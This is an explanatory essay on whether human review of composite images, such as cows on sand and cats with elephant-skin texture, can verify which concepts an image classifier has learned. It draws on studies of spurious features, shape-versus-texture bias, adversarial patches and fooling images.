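# Can human inspection verify which concepts a vision model has learned?

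## What it means to verify a learned concept by looking

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as "cow" or "camel". Its makers collect labelled pictures and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers, often many millions of them, until its answers match the labels, so nobody writes its rules by hand. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple calculations arranged in layers. Training rewards a right answer however the network reached it, so the network may learn the category its makers want it to recognise (the intended concept) or a different rule that gives the same labels on the training pictures. The rule that the trained network actually uses to assign labels is its learned concept.

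A mismatch between the learned concept and the intended one can stay hidden until conditions change. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) mentions a pneumonia detector that worked on X-rays from a number of hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. One way to look for a mismatch in advance is to build composite images, which are synthetic images that combine cues or parts from two or more labelled classes. Researchers record how the network labels each image, and people, called reviewers, judge what the image shows or what the network responds to in it. The method is attractive because people can recognize a cow even though nobody can write the concept down as a formula and compare it with the network's. It is less clear whether a reviewer's approval can confirm that the network learned the intended concept, or whether review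 only catches some of the cases in which it did not.

### From a picture to a probability

The network receives a colour picture as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer before. A unit is a single neuron or channel in a layer, where a channel is the same neuron repeated at every position in the image. A unit's activation is the number it produces for a given picture. According to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of a longer article on a network called GoogLeNet, early layers detect edges, later layers detect textures and patterns, and even later layers detect parts of objects.

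The last layer produces one score per class, the logit. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in the longer article, which has the same title, suggest reading a logit as the evidence for a class and the probability as the likelihood of the class given all the evidence. A function called softmax converts the one into the other. With two classes, a score of a for "cow" and a score of b for "camel", it gives

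P(cow) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

The probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Scores of 4 and 2 give "cow" a probability of about 88%, and so do scores of 1 and −1, even though the evidence for both animals is weaker. A probability can therefore rise because the evidence for the other class has fallen, and Olah and colleagues note that this is often the easiest way to raise it. This matters especially for composites, which contain pieces of more than one class.

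### Units, features and the images that stand for them

To find out why a model gives a particular score, researchers look at its intermediate layers. They often treat a unit, or a direction across many units (a fixed way of weighting their activations), as representing one thing the network detects. Such a unit or direction is a network feature. Single units are a doubtful choice because some respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues show one in GoogLeNet that responds to the faces of cats and foxes and also to car bodies. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one concept.

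People look at images that produce a high activation because they cannot read the activation directly. A feature visualization is an image that a computer synthesises to activate a feature strongly. The computer starts from random noise, calculates which way to change each pixel to raise the activation, changes the pixels slightly that way, and repeats. A natural exemplar is a real image from a dataset that activates the feature strongly. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski et al., 2020) compares the two as aids to human observers.

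Natural exemplars can mislead because things that occur together in photographs also occur together in the exemplars. Olah and colleagues favour synthesis for separating causes from things that merely correlate with them. But synthesis without constraints produces high-frequency noise that no one can interpret, and the constraints that make the image look natural bring back the misleading correlations.

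Looking can also be combined with intervention. In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) inspected the image patches that most activated features of an aircraft classifier and found that several features corresponded to recognisable aircraft structures. Sharma then blurred patches and suppressed selected features to measure the effect on the class scores.

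### Cows on grass, camels on sand

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a thought experiment in which someone trains a network on labelled photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts. The network then fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches, and its makers realise that it has learned to distinguish green landscapes from beige ones. The background is a cue, meaning a property of an image that could support a label, as are the animal's outline and hide. Grass is a spurious feature because it goes with the label "cow" in the training data but is not part of the intended concept. Arjovsky and colleagues suggest, as a rough criterion, that a correlation is spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it did in the past.

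If most, but not all, of the cows in the training set stand on grass, the few on sand count against a rule based on the background. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) considers a training set with no such exceptions. Every cow is on grass and every camel is on sand, so a classifier that uses the animal and one that uses the background both achieve perfect accuracy. The paper also states the general point formally. For a distribution (a source of pictures) and a small tolerance ε, the ε-optimal set contains every function whose average error on that distribution is at most ε. Any two functions in the set give nearly identical predictions on pictures from the source, so more pictures from it cannot favour one over the other, whether they are used for training or held back for testing. A different kind of picture can distinguish between them. Given a cow in the desert, the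 animal rule returns "cow" and the background rule returns "camel". Compositing images is one way to make such pictures.

### Three things "it has learned the concept" may mean

Someone who claims that a network has learned the concept "cow" may mean only that it labels ordinary images, those that resemble the training data, as its makers would. The usual test of a classifier measures this by splitting a set of images at random, training on one part and testing on the other. Geirhos and colleagues show that a network can pass this test using a rule its makers didn't intend. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons at the top left or bottom right. It did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the positions changed. Rules based on shape, location or the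 number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) would all have passed the ordinary test, and the network had learned location. This was partly due to its design, since a convolutional network, which applies the same calculation at every position, could not have learned the location rule.

A stronger claim is that the labels agree on all images, including cows on beaches and cows in charcoal drawings. Such agreement would be enough for most practical purposes. But "all" needs to exclude some images, such as white noise, which Geirhos and colleagues leave out of fair tests because no label for it is correct.

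A still stronger claim is that the network gives the same labels for the same reasons. Complete agreement on labels would not establish this, because a lookup table of every image and its label would also agree completely. Geirhos and colleagues describe a "same strategy assumption", the habit of inferring a human-like method from human-like performance, and illustrate it with an anecdote from animal research. Rats in a maze appeared to tell subtle colours apart, although their eyes are poorly equipped for it. They were smelling the paint, and the ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour.

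The same gap exists inside a network. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023), a critique of research on explainable AI, accepts that some nodes are active when a certain concept is present, but argues that they do not share the concept's causal role. *ANNs and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) draws a similar conclusion about single units in artificial neural networks, but allows that the networks probably learn some human concepts along with some non-human ones. Klotz and colleagues explain that a feature's activation can follow an attribute because of background cues or things that tend to occur with it. They propose changing only that attribute and checking whether the activation changes as it should.

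Even if a network's makers only want correct labels, its reasons still matter. Nobody can check every image, but a true account of the reasons would let someone judge from a handful of images how the network will label the rest. If the network recognises the animal by its shape, nobody needs to test it on every colour of sand. An explanation is called faithful if it names what actually changes the network's output.

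### What a set of instances leaves open

The cow and camel problem is one case of a more general problem. In *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, Räz (2023) argues that a partial set of instances underdetermines the meaning of a concept. He uses a distinction, going back to Gottlob Frege, between a concept's extension, which is the collection of things that fall under it, and its meaning, which includes its relations to other concepts. The meaning of "cat", for example, includes that a cat is an animal, has a head and four legs, and usually has fur. People who label pictures draw on the meaning, but the network receives only the labelled instances. These are only part of the extension, and more than one meaning fits any such part. Räz argues that the same difficulty arises when people try to read a concept back out of a trained network, because they again specify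 or recognise it through instances.

Network dissection matches the image region that most activates a neuron with regions that a segmentation program has labeled from a fixed list of names. In a network trained to classify scenes such as airfields and hangars, it found the concept "airplane". The best name on the list may still be wrong if the right one is missing. Philosophers, following Bas van Fraassen, call this the "bad lot" argument. People who inspect the regions themselves are not limited to the list, but the same region can be described in more than one way. Where a person sees a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars.

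Feature visualization has the same weakness. In an example from Olah and colleagues, one synthesised image suggested that a unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. When the researchers generated further images and forced them to differ from each other, some had no eyes, and fur texture was the better description. The real images that activated the unit included one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur.

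Räz connects the plane and the tube with the indeterminacy of reference, a thesis of the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) describes Quine's example, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language call out "gavagai" while pointing to a rabbit in the grass. The word might refer to the rabbit, to an undetached part of it, or to a stage in its existence, and all of these fit every possible observation. The parallel is looser than Räz suggests, because a picture of a shiny barred tube with no wings would distinguish the tube from the plane. More images could therefore reduce the uncertainty in Räz's example, but not in Quine's. For a classifier, Quine's kind of uncertainty would affect only the claim about reasons, since rules that agree on every image also produce the same labels.

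People also learn words from instances, and they mostly understand each other. Rane and colleagues attribute this to common ground: two people may picture different apples, but similar sensory, social and linguistic experience brings their meanings close enough. They argue that a machine needs to meet a higher standard of proof because it lacks that background.

Räz argues that confidence in a concept should rise if several methods with unrelated flaws detect it, although this "will not yield an absolute confirmation". He also recommends synthetic datasets with labels for intermediate parts, such as body parts and textures, because they give researchers more control over the meaning of what they test. Composite images offer similar control, since whoever builds them chooses which parts to include.

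### Refuting and verifying

Verifying a learned concept means showing that it matches the intended one over a stated range of images. Lee and colleagues count two functions f and g as equivalent on a set of images D if f(x) = g(x) for every image x in D. Let f be the network's rule, g the intended one, and D the stated range. A single image on which f and g differ is enough to refute the claim that the network learned the intended concept. Verification requires f and g to agree on all of D, but reviewers will have seen only a small part of it. Any function that matches g on that part and differs from it elsewhere would have passed the same review.

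If the network labels the cow in the desert "camel", it has not learned the intended concept. If it answers "cow", that excludes only the rule based on the background, because a rule based on the markings of the hide or the absence of a hump might have given the same answer. Lee and colleagues write that the label of one such image resolves the ambiguity. This is correct if the intended concept and the background rule are the only candidates, but methods that generate rival rules can add more. Looking at images does sometimes provide evidence that a network has learned the wrong concept. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, an online post about one method for generating rival rules, a figure suggested that a classifier relied on luminosity instead of "tankiness".

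### The argument for verification

Suppose reviewers check a network's labels on a set of composite images, including cows on sand and camels on grass, and find every label correct. They conclude that the network has learned the intended concept. This conclusion follows if five premises hold.

1. The composites contain the intended cues and no others that matter. A cow pasted onto sand sets the animal against the ground only if the image really contains both, and if the pasting has left no trace that affects the network's answer.
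2. What the reviewer sees is what moves the network. The reviewer sees a cow; the premise requires that the cow, and nothing else in the image, produced the score for "cow". It is not enough for the composite to be plausible, i.e. to look to a person like something that could be photographed, because plausibility is a matter of how people see the image and says nothing about its effect on the network.
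3. Reviewers can recognise what they see and notice when it is wrong. This covers their reading of the composite and also their reading of any visualization or exemplar that comes with it.
4. The intended concept gives the composite a correct label. For a cow on sand it does. For an animal with a cow's head and a camel's hump, someone would have to say what the label is before anyone could call the network right.
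5. Agreement on the reviewed images extends to the rest of the stated range.

Showing that a network has not learned the intended concept requires fewer of these premises. If an image within the stated range has a correct label, and a reviewer notices that the network labels it differently, then the network has not learned the intended concept, whatever caused it to give that label and whatever it does on other images. The reviewer needs the second premise again to say which wrong concept the network has learned.

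## How composite images are made and whether they contain what was intended

The first premise is that composites contain the intended cues and no others that matter. Whether they do depends on how they are made. Some methods are much more likely than others to lose a cue, carry over something unwanted from the source pictures, or introduce artifacts.

### Blending two whole pictures

The simplest construction averages two pictures pixel by pixel. *mixup* (2017) proposes it as a way to train networks:

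x̃ = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

ỹ = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two pictures, λ is a number between 0 and 1, and each label y is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. If λ is 0.7, a pixel with brightness 200 in a picture of a cow and 100 in a picture of a camel gets brightness 170, and the label becomes 0.7 "cow" and 0.3 "camel". *GenLabel* (2022) gives an example with single numbers in place of pictures. Mixing points at 0 and 1 produces a point at λ, and the label of this new point gives weight λ to the class of the point at 1.

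Blending images is meant to make the network's output change linearly between training examples, which, according to *mixup*, reduces erratic predictions elsewhere. Blends can do this without anyone looking at them. They are much less useful for finding out which concept a network learned, because the formula gives everything in a picture the same weight. If a blend is 0.7 cow on grass and 0.3 camel on sand, the cow and the grass both have a weight of 0.7, so a network that relies on the animal and one that relies on the background are both likely to answer "cow". The formula also sets the label regardless of what people see in the blend, and a small share of a boldly striped zebra may be easier to see than a large share of a pale horse.

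### Cutting out and pasting

Pasting can separate the animal from the ground. It needs a mask m, a grid with a 1 at every pixel of the object and a 0 everywhere else. With f for the picture that supplies the object and b for the one that supplies the background, the composite is

x = m ⊙ f + (1 − m) ⊙ b,

where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

In *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, Sauer and Geiger (2021) report the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, on two sets of composite images that Xiao and colleagues built in 2020. The network was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The images came from nine broad classes. In one set, each object was pasted onto a background from its own class, and in the other, onto one from a random class. The network correctly labelled 95.6% of the original images, 86.2% of those with a background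 from the same class and 78.9% of those with a random one.

Xiao and colleagues use the difference between the last two figures, 7.3 percentage points, to measure how much a classifier depends on backgrounds. The drop from the original pictures to the same-class composites is larger, at 9.4 points, even though the new backgrounds still suit the label. Cut edges, mismatched lighting or the loss of an object's own surroundings might each explain part of this drop, but the figures do not separate their effects. So when a network misclassifies a cow pasted onto sand, the error may come from the pasting rather than the sand. A set of same-class composites helps to distinguish the two causes, but a reviewer looking at one image cannot make that comparison.

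### Generating shape, texture and background separately

Sauer and Geiger's method generates the parts instead of cutting them out. A generator is a network that turns random numbers and a class label into a picture. They start from BigGAN, a generator already trained on ImageNet, and retrain copies of it to produce the shape, texture and background. The shape generator produces a mask. For texture, they cut patches from the places where the object probably is, arrange them in a grid, and train a generator to fill the whole frame with similar material. They train the background generator to lower the score of a program that detects conspicuous objects, until the object shrinks and disappears.

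During training, the shape, texture and background generators all receive the same label, and the pasting formula has to combine their outputs into an image close to an ordinary BigGAN picture. After training, each generator can receive a different label. One resulting image has the shape of a glass of red wine, the texture of carbonara and a baseball background. With 1,000 classes, there are a billion possible combinations.

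For handwritten digits, there is good evidence that the method separates shape from colour and texture. Sauer and Geiger used training digits whose colour matched their class and test digits whose colour was random. A network trained only on the original digits got 35.9% of the test digits right, and one also trained on the recombined digits got 95.1%. In two harder versions, accuracy rose from about 10%, or chance, to 89.0% and 85.7%. The recombined digits must therefore have carried the digit's shape independently of its colour or texture.

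The evidence for photographs is weaker. When the object is very small, such as a bird high in the sky, the texture generator still produces large areas of sky. Some backgrounds keep a remnant of the original object, such as a dog's snout. Sauer and Geiger consider this harmless because another object will cover it, but it will only do so if it is big enough and in the right place. The pictures also lose realism. Their Inception Score, which rates generated pictures by how clearly a classifier labels them and how varied the labels are, is 130.2, against 202.9 for BigGAN, and it was measured on pictures whose three labels agree. Sauer and Geiger think such scores don't apply to mixed pictures, so they judged those by eye and by their effect on classifiers trained with them.

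In this method, "shape" means an object's silhouette, and "texture" means everything inside it. Sauer and Geiger deliberately kept local structure, such as the position of an eye, in the texture. A composite with a rabbit's shape and a dog's texture may therefore contain a dog's eyes, which most people would not call texture. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (2022) objects that the fixed design does not extend to cases where the number of factors behind an image is unknown. Sauer and Geiger say the design fails in scenes with several objects and in tasks such as medical imaging, where foreground and background may have no clear boundary.

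### Editing a photograph by instruction

Recent image models can edit a photograph in response to a written request. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, asked OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 to remove one concept from each picture and change the rest as little as possible. For example, they had it remove the grass, the roundness or the plastic from pictures of golf balls. The intended result is easy to describe for grass, but it is much harder to say what a golf ball without roundness should look like.

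To check the edits, they measured how far removing each concept lowered the classifiers' probability for the class and a separate score for the concept's importance. Larger falls in one tended to go with larger falls in the other, with a rank correlation of 0.656, where 1 would mean identical order. They treat this as a sign that the removal worked, but an edit that damaged the photograph in general could also lower both numbers. To show that the edit removed only the concept, someone would have to compare the rest of the picture before and after.

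Astolfi and colleagues also tested images made from a written prompt alone. They chose 41 concepts, such as "striped" and "steeple", and had three image models produce 200 pictures of each. For each concept, they computed a direction inside a classifier by subtracting the average activations for unrelated pictures from the average for pictures of the concept. They did this once with synthetic pictures and once with real ones, and compared the two directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.54 for both Flux 1.1 and GPT-Image-1, and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. For "cloister", Stable Diffusion's pictures scored 0.89 and GPT-Image-1's scored 0.39.

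The synthetic pictures of a concept also varied less than the real ones. Measured with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions, the average similarity between pictures of the same concept was 0.74 for real pictures and between 0.86 and 0.91 for synthetic ones. A composite made from generated parts may therefore show a recognisable cloister and still be a rather different input to the classifier from photographs of cloisters.

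### One object's shape with another's texture

Researchers have tested one kind of composite on people and networks more thoroughly than the others. It comes from style transfer, which starts with a content image, such as a cat, and a style image, such as elephant skin. A computer passes both through a trained network and then adjusts the pixels of a new image. It tries to match the cat's activations position by position, and to match the skin in a summary called the Gram matrix. The entry for channels i and j is

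G_ij = Σ_p F_ip F_jp,

where F_ip is the activation of channel i at position p. The sum runs over all positions, so the matrix records which channels are active together but not where. The result looks like a cat made of elephant skin.

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) used such images in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to test whether convolutional networks (CNNs) recognise objects by shape or by texture. They had first tried line drawings and silhouettes, on which networks did much worse than people. But the networks had not been trained on drawings and might have failed for that reason alone. Images in which shape and texture conflict seemed a fairer test because they keep more of the statistics of photographs.

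The study used 160 pictures of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, covering 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. All four networks tested had labelled every one of these pictures correctly. The researchers made five composites for each of the 256 pairings of a shape category with a texture category, 1,280 in all, and later left out the 80 whose shape and texture came from the same category. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click one of 16 icons. The researchers told them that there was no right or wrong answer.

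The score from this experiment, called shape bias, counts only answers that match one of the two cues:

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

People scored 95.9%, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. ResNet-50 gave the cat in elephant skin a 63.9% probability of being an Indian elephant, and "cat" was not among its top three answers.

Two more groups of ten people saw the same images with different instructions. Those told to go by shape answered almost exactly as the neutral group had, and those told to go by texture still gave many shape answers. In another control, Geirhos and colleagues cut object silhouettes out of texture pictures instead of using style transfer. People again preferred shape, and the networks' bias toward texture was weaker.

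### What the stylised images contain

Geirhos and colleagues mention in a footnote that a substantial fraction of the composites seemed hard to recognise, for both people and networks. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how serious this is in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. One problem is that shape leaks into the texture. If style transfer separated shape from texture cleanly, how well networks recognise a class from its transferred texture would be unrelated to how well they recognise it from outlines, but Kim and colleagues found that the two were correlated. The "shape" cue was impure too, because success with it correlated with success on edge drawings but hardly at all with success on whole silhouettes.

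Style transfer also gives no control over how much of each cue appears in the image, and one cue often hides the other. For example, the keyboard is unrecognisable in an image of a keyboard with elephant texture, and the bear is not visible in an image of a bear with clock texture.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement set called REFINED-BIAS. Its shape images are white contours on black, and its texture images are rearranged patches cut from inside the object. They had 88 people label images, 66 from the new set and 22 from the old one. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa,

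κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ),

where P is the proportion of pairs of raters who gave the same answer and Pₑ is the proportion expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| | Old images, shape | Old images, texture | New images, shape | New images, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people (kappa) | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| People's average accuracy | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
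| CNNs' average accuracy over all labels | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |

When people tried to name the texture in the old images, they were wrong more often than right, while the networks had more trouble with shape. The balance between two cues therefore depends on whether a person or a network is classifying the image, and a composite that looks evenly mixed to a reviewer may strongly favor one cue for the network.

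The improvement on the new images doesn't show that better composites are available, because each new image contains only one cue and so isn't a composite. Kim and colleagues also chose classes with a distinctive shape (an hourglass) or texture (a strawberry), and their measure gave mixed results on less distinctive classes. The raters were members of the researchers' lab and their acquaintances. The raters' results are still strong evidence about the old images, because they could not reliably find the textures even though they had seen examples of every class beforehand.

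People also inspected the new images one by one and removed those that didn't show the intended cue. When Kim and colleagues regenerated the set without this step, their conclusions about the networks stayed the same. In this case, the quality of the images came mostly from how they were made.

### The same score for very different networks

Shape bias is calculated only from the answers that name a composite's shape or texture, so it doesn't show how often a network recognises either one. Kim and colleagues give the example of a network with 8% accuracy on shape and 2% on texture, which has a shape bias of 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. A network with 80% and 20% has the same shape bias, 80/(80 + 20). On 1,000 composites, the first network would name one of the two cues 100 times, and the second would do so every time.

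Restricting the labels makes this worse. ImageNet networks classify images into 1,000 classes, but the experiment compares only a few categories. Suppose a network scores "rabbit" highest for a picture of a cat, and "cat" second. If "rabbit" is not a permitted category, "cat" moves to first place and the network is counted as recognising a cat. On the old images, this restriction raised the networks' average accuracy from 4% to 20% for shape and from 21% to 30% for texture.

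Kim and colleagues replace accuracy with the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all the labels, so a correct label in second place counts for 1/2. They calculate this separately for shape and texture. In one check, they test BagNet-9, a network that can only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels and so cannot follow an outline. As expected, it scores much lower for shape (0.05) than for texture (0.72).

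Separate scores for shape and texture matter most when shape bias, which is a ratio, rises even though the network has not become better at recognising shapes. This happened in one ResNet-50 given strong adversarial training, which exposes a network to images with tiny changes chosen to mislead it. On the old composites, with restricted labels, its shape bias was about 74%, compared with 22% for the ordinary network. On the new images, it scored lower than the ordinary network for both shape (0.43 against 0.56) and texture.

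### Removing a cue instead of opposing it

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) adds two objections to the original experiment. First, style transfer covers the background as well as the object with texture, so a network that collects evidence from every part of the image receives far more texture than shape. Second, people answered by clicking silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. More generally, when cues conflict, a network may prefer one because it is conspicuous, even if it doesn't need that cue in ordinary photographs.

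Their alternative is to weaken one cue at a time and measure how much accuracy remains. They cut photographs into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the tiles to disrupt global shape, and used a 6 by 6 grid to disrupt local shape as well. They also smoothed surfaces to reduce texture, and removed colour. Twenty people labelled pictures from a set of 800, choosing from written names instead of icons. The results below are proportions of the accuracy on unaltered pictures.

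| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that the ordinary ResNet-50 relies mainly on local shape and is not inherently biased towards texture. The table supports the claim about shape better than the claim about texture, because the treatments were not equally strong. In their measurements on 800 photographs, smoothing left about 52% of the texture, whereas fine shuffling left about 18% of the shape. A network that depended on texture could therefore still have performed quite well on the smoothed images. They acknowledge that suppression only reduces a cue and can add artifacts, such as the edges of shuffled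 tiles. The sizes of the drops therefore cannot be used to rank the cues precisely.

The comparison between networks is more reliable because all of them were tested on the same images. Modern training more than doubled the performance ResNet-50 retained after fine shuffling, and CLIP came close to human performance on every treatment. Burgert and colleagues also found that the same architecture relied more on texture when trained on satellite and aerial images, and more on colour when trained on several kinds of medical images.

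### What is left of the original finding

Defenders of the 2018 result can answer several of these objections from its own definitions and controls. Geirhos and colleagues define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same throughout, and they allow it to contain small shapes, so their "bottle texture" is a picture of many bottles. They hypothesised that networks rely more on local textures than on the global shapes of objects. On that reading, Burgert and colleagues' result partly agrees with the hypothesis, because ResNet-50 kept 83% of its accuracy when coarse shuffling destroyed the overall shape and lost most of its accuracy only when the tiles became small. This reply works, but it weakens the claim, because a network that recognises small arrangements of contours is using shape in the everyday sense, even if it ignores the object's overall outline.

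Leaked shape and textured backgrounds in the composites don't force texture answers on their own, since a ResNet-50 can be trained to favor shape. When Geirhos and colleagues trained one on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class, its shape bias on the same kind of composites rose from 22% to 81%. Of the classifiers trained on Sauer and Geiger's generated pictures, one trained to name the shape scored 55% and one trained to name the texture scored 17%, compared with 21% for the ordinary network. The composites can therefore detect differences produced by training, but the adversarially trained networks suggest that not every such difference reflects better shape recognition.

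The restricted labels don't account for the finding either. Kim and colleagues report that ResNet-50's texture preference on the old images is 78% with restricted labels and 81% with all of them. On their new single-cue images, the same network's scores for shape and texture are almost equal. The preference thus appears when the two cues compete in a stylised image, but not when each is shown clearly on its own.

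The contrast with people is less certain than it appears from the original percentages. The icons were present under every instruction, so the controls don't address Burgert and colleagues' objection to the icons. When Kim and colleagues asked raters for both cues, the raters named the shape correctly almost twice as often as the texture, so some of the 95.9% may reflect textures that people could not make out.

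The original experiment still supports the claim that, on its own images, ordinary ImageNet networks usually give the label that matches the texture, people usually give the label that matches the shape, and different training can change a network's answers. It does not establish that networks recognise ordinary photographs by texture alone. A reviewer who sees only the cat in elephant skin and the answer "Indian elephant" cannot tell whether the answer came from the pattern of the skin, from small contours that came with it, or from the skin that fills the background.

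## Why implausible images can change a network's answer

ResNet-50 labelled the picture of a cat with elephant skin as readily as it labels a photograph, though no such cat exists. Many composites look just as impossible, and a reviewer may want to set them aside for that reason. Whether that is sensible depends on how a network reaches a confident answer about a picture unlike any it was trained on.

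### A score for every grid of numbers

A classifier computes scores for any grid of numbers of the right size. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible pictures has more than 362,000 digits, whereas the ImageNet training set holds about 1.3 million pictures. Training corrects the network's answers on those pictures, which usually improves its answers on similar ones but constrains its answers on the rest very little.

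Softmax makes the probabilities add up to 1, so some class always comes top. That doesn't explain why a network gives confident answers to nonsense images, since equal scores for "cow" and "camel" would give each only 50%. *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2015) suggests, as its leading hypothesis, that a classifier learns to divide the space of all pictures into one region per class, and that a region may be far larger than the part its training pictures occupy. A synthetic image could then lie deep inside the "cow" region, and so get a high probability, while being far from any picture of a real cow.

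Suppose a network tells cows from camels by a single cue. Its score for "cow" minus its score for "camel" equals t, the strength of the cue, and t lies between −2 and 2 in every training picture. At t = 2, the probability of "cow" is 88%. An image that exaggerates the cue to t = 10 gets 99.995%. Throughout training, a stronger cue meant more evidence for "cow", and there were no pictures beyond t = 2 from which the network could have learned a limit.

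A classifier estimates p(y | x), the probability of label y given picture x, but not p(x), how likely such a picture is to turn up. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model of both, p(y, x) = p(y | x) p(x), might be harder to fool, because it could give less weight to a label when p(x) is low. A reviewer who calls a composite implausible is judging something close to p(x), which an ordinary classifier doesn't calculate.

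### How evidence adds up

The last step of many convolutional networks, including GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, is a simple sum. The score for class c is

s_c = b_c + (1/N) Σ_p w_c · h_p,

where h_p is the list of activations at position p in the final grid, w_c is the list of weights for the class, N is the number of positions and b_c is a constant. Each position makes its own contribution, and the sum contains no term for whether the thing at one position belongs with the thing at another. Arrangement still has some influence, because each activation depends on a whole region of the picture. But if a fin in one corner and a row of teeth in another both support "shark", both count, whether or not they are parts of one animal.

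The sum is exact only for the last layer. For earlier layers, *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) approximates a contribution by multiplying the activations by the rate at which the class score would rise as they increased. That rate depends on the rest of the picture, so the same patch can contribute different amounts in different photographs.

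### The baseball and the whale

Carter and colleagues used these contributions to find a strange composite image and predict that it would change the network's answer. They ran a million training images through GoogLeNet and recorded the activations at one random position in each. They placed similar activations near each other on a map, averaged those in each cell of a grid, and synthesised an image for each average. The result, an activation atlas, shows what the network commonly detects and which class each detection supports.

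Carter and colleagues compared the detections that favour "grey whale" with those that favour "great white shark". One that favoured the shark looked like the red stitching on a baseball, and it supported "baseball" more than any other class. They inferred that a single detector responds both to the stitching and to a shark's white teeth and pink inner mouth. They pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". When they made the ball larger, the answer changed to "baseball".

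As an invented example, suppose the whale photograph scores 4.0 for "grey whale" and 2.0 for "great white shark". With only these two classes, softmax gives the whale a probability of 88%. If adding the baseball raises the shark's score to 4.5, the shark gets 62%, even though the whale's score is still 4.0. Now suppose a larger ball raises the shark's score to 5.0 and the score for a third class, "baseball", to 7.0, while the whale's stays the same. "Baseball" then gets 84%, the shark 11% and the whale 4%.

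The ball could also produce the same 62% by covering part of the whale. If this lowered the whale's score from 4.0 to 1.5, and the ball added nothing to the shark's score, the difference between the two would again be 0.5. Carter and colleagues therefore also compared each of their patches with a patch of random noise, which hides as much of the animal but shows no stitching.

For each of several pairs of classes, the researchers tried ten patches on 1,000 training images. The patches changed the network's answer to the intended class in about 2 of 5 images, or about half with the best choice of corner and size. The researchers warn that many pairs of classes yield no such patch and that they tested only one network. The baseball example shows that a network can combine evidence in this way, but not how often a randomly chosen odd object would change its answer.

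### Confident answers to unrecognisable images

Composites contain recognisable things, but Nguyen and colleagues had shown four years earlier that a network can be just as confident about images in which people recognise nothing. Their program kept the best image so far for each class, made random changes to copies, and replaced a class's image whenever a changed copy got a higher probability for that class. One version changed pixels independently, which produced images like television static. In another, a small network calculated each pixel's colour from its position, which produced stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. AlexNet's median probability over the 1,000 ImageNet classes was 22% for the static and 88% for the patterns.

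Many of the patterns contained features of the class they were labeled as. The "starfish" image had the blue of water and the orange of a starfish, and the "baseball" image had red stitching on white. When Nguyen and colleagues erased some copies of a repeated element, the network's confidence in the class often fell slightly, so the extra copies had been raising it. They argue that a network that had learned the overall structure of objects should become less confident when an image contains many pairs of fox ears.

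AlexNet dates from 2012, and newer networks might not have the same problem. In *SPOOF*, Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025) repeated the experiments on AlexNet, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which divides a picture into square patches and relates each patch to all the others. They also tried a simpler search that starts from a black picture and changes one random value at a time, keeping only the changes that raise the probability. The table gives the median probability for the chosen class.

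| | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns, 2015 settings | 91% | 52% | 79% |
| Patterns, longer search | 99% | 82% | 92% |
| Static, 2015 settings | 26% | 29% | 95% |
| Static, longer search | 99.9% | 80% | 99.5% |
| Dots on black | 97% | 98% | 99.6% |

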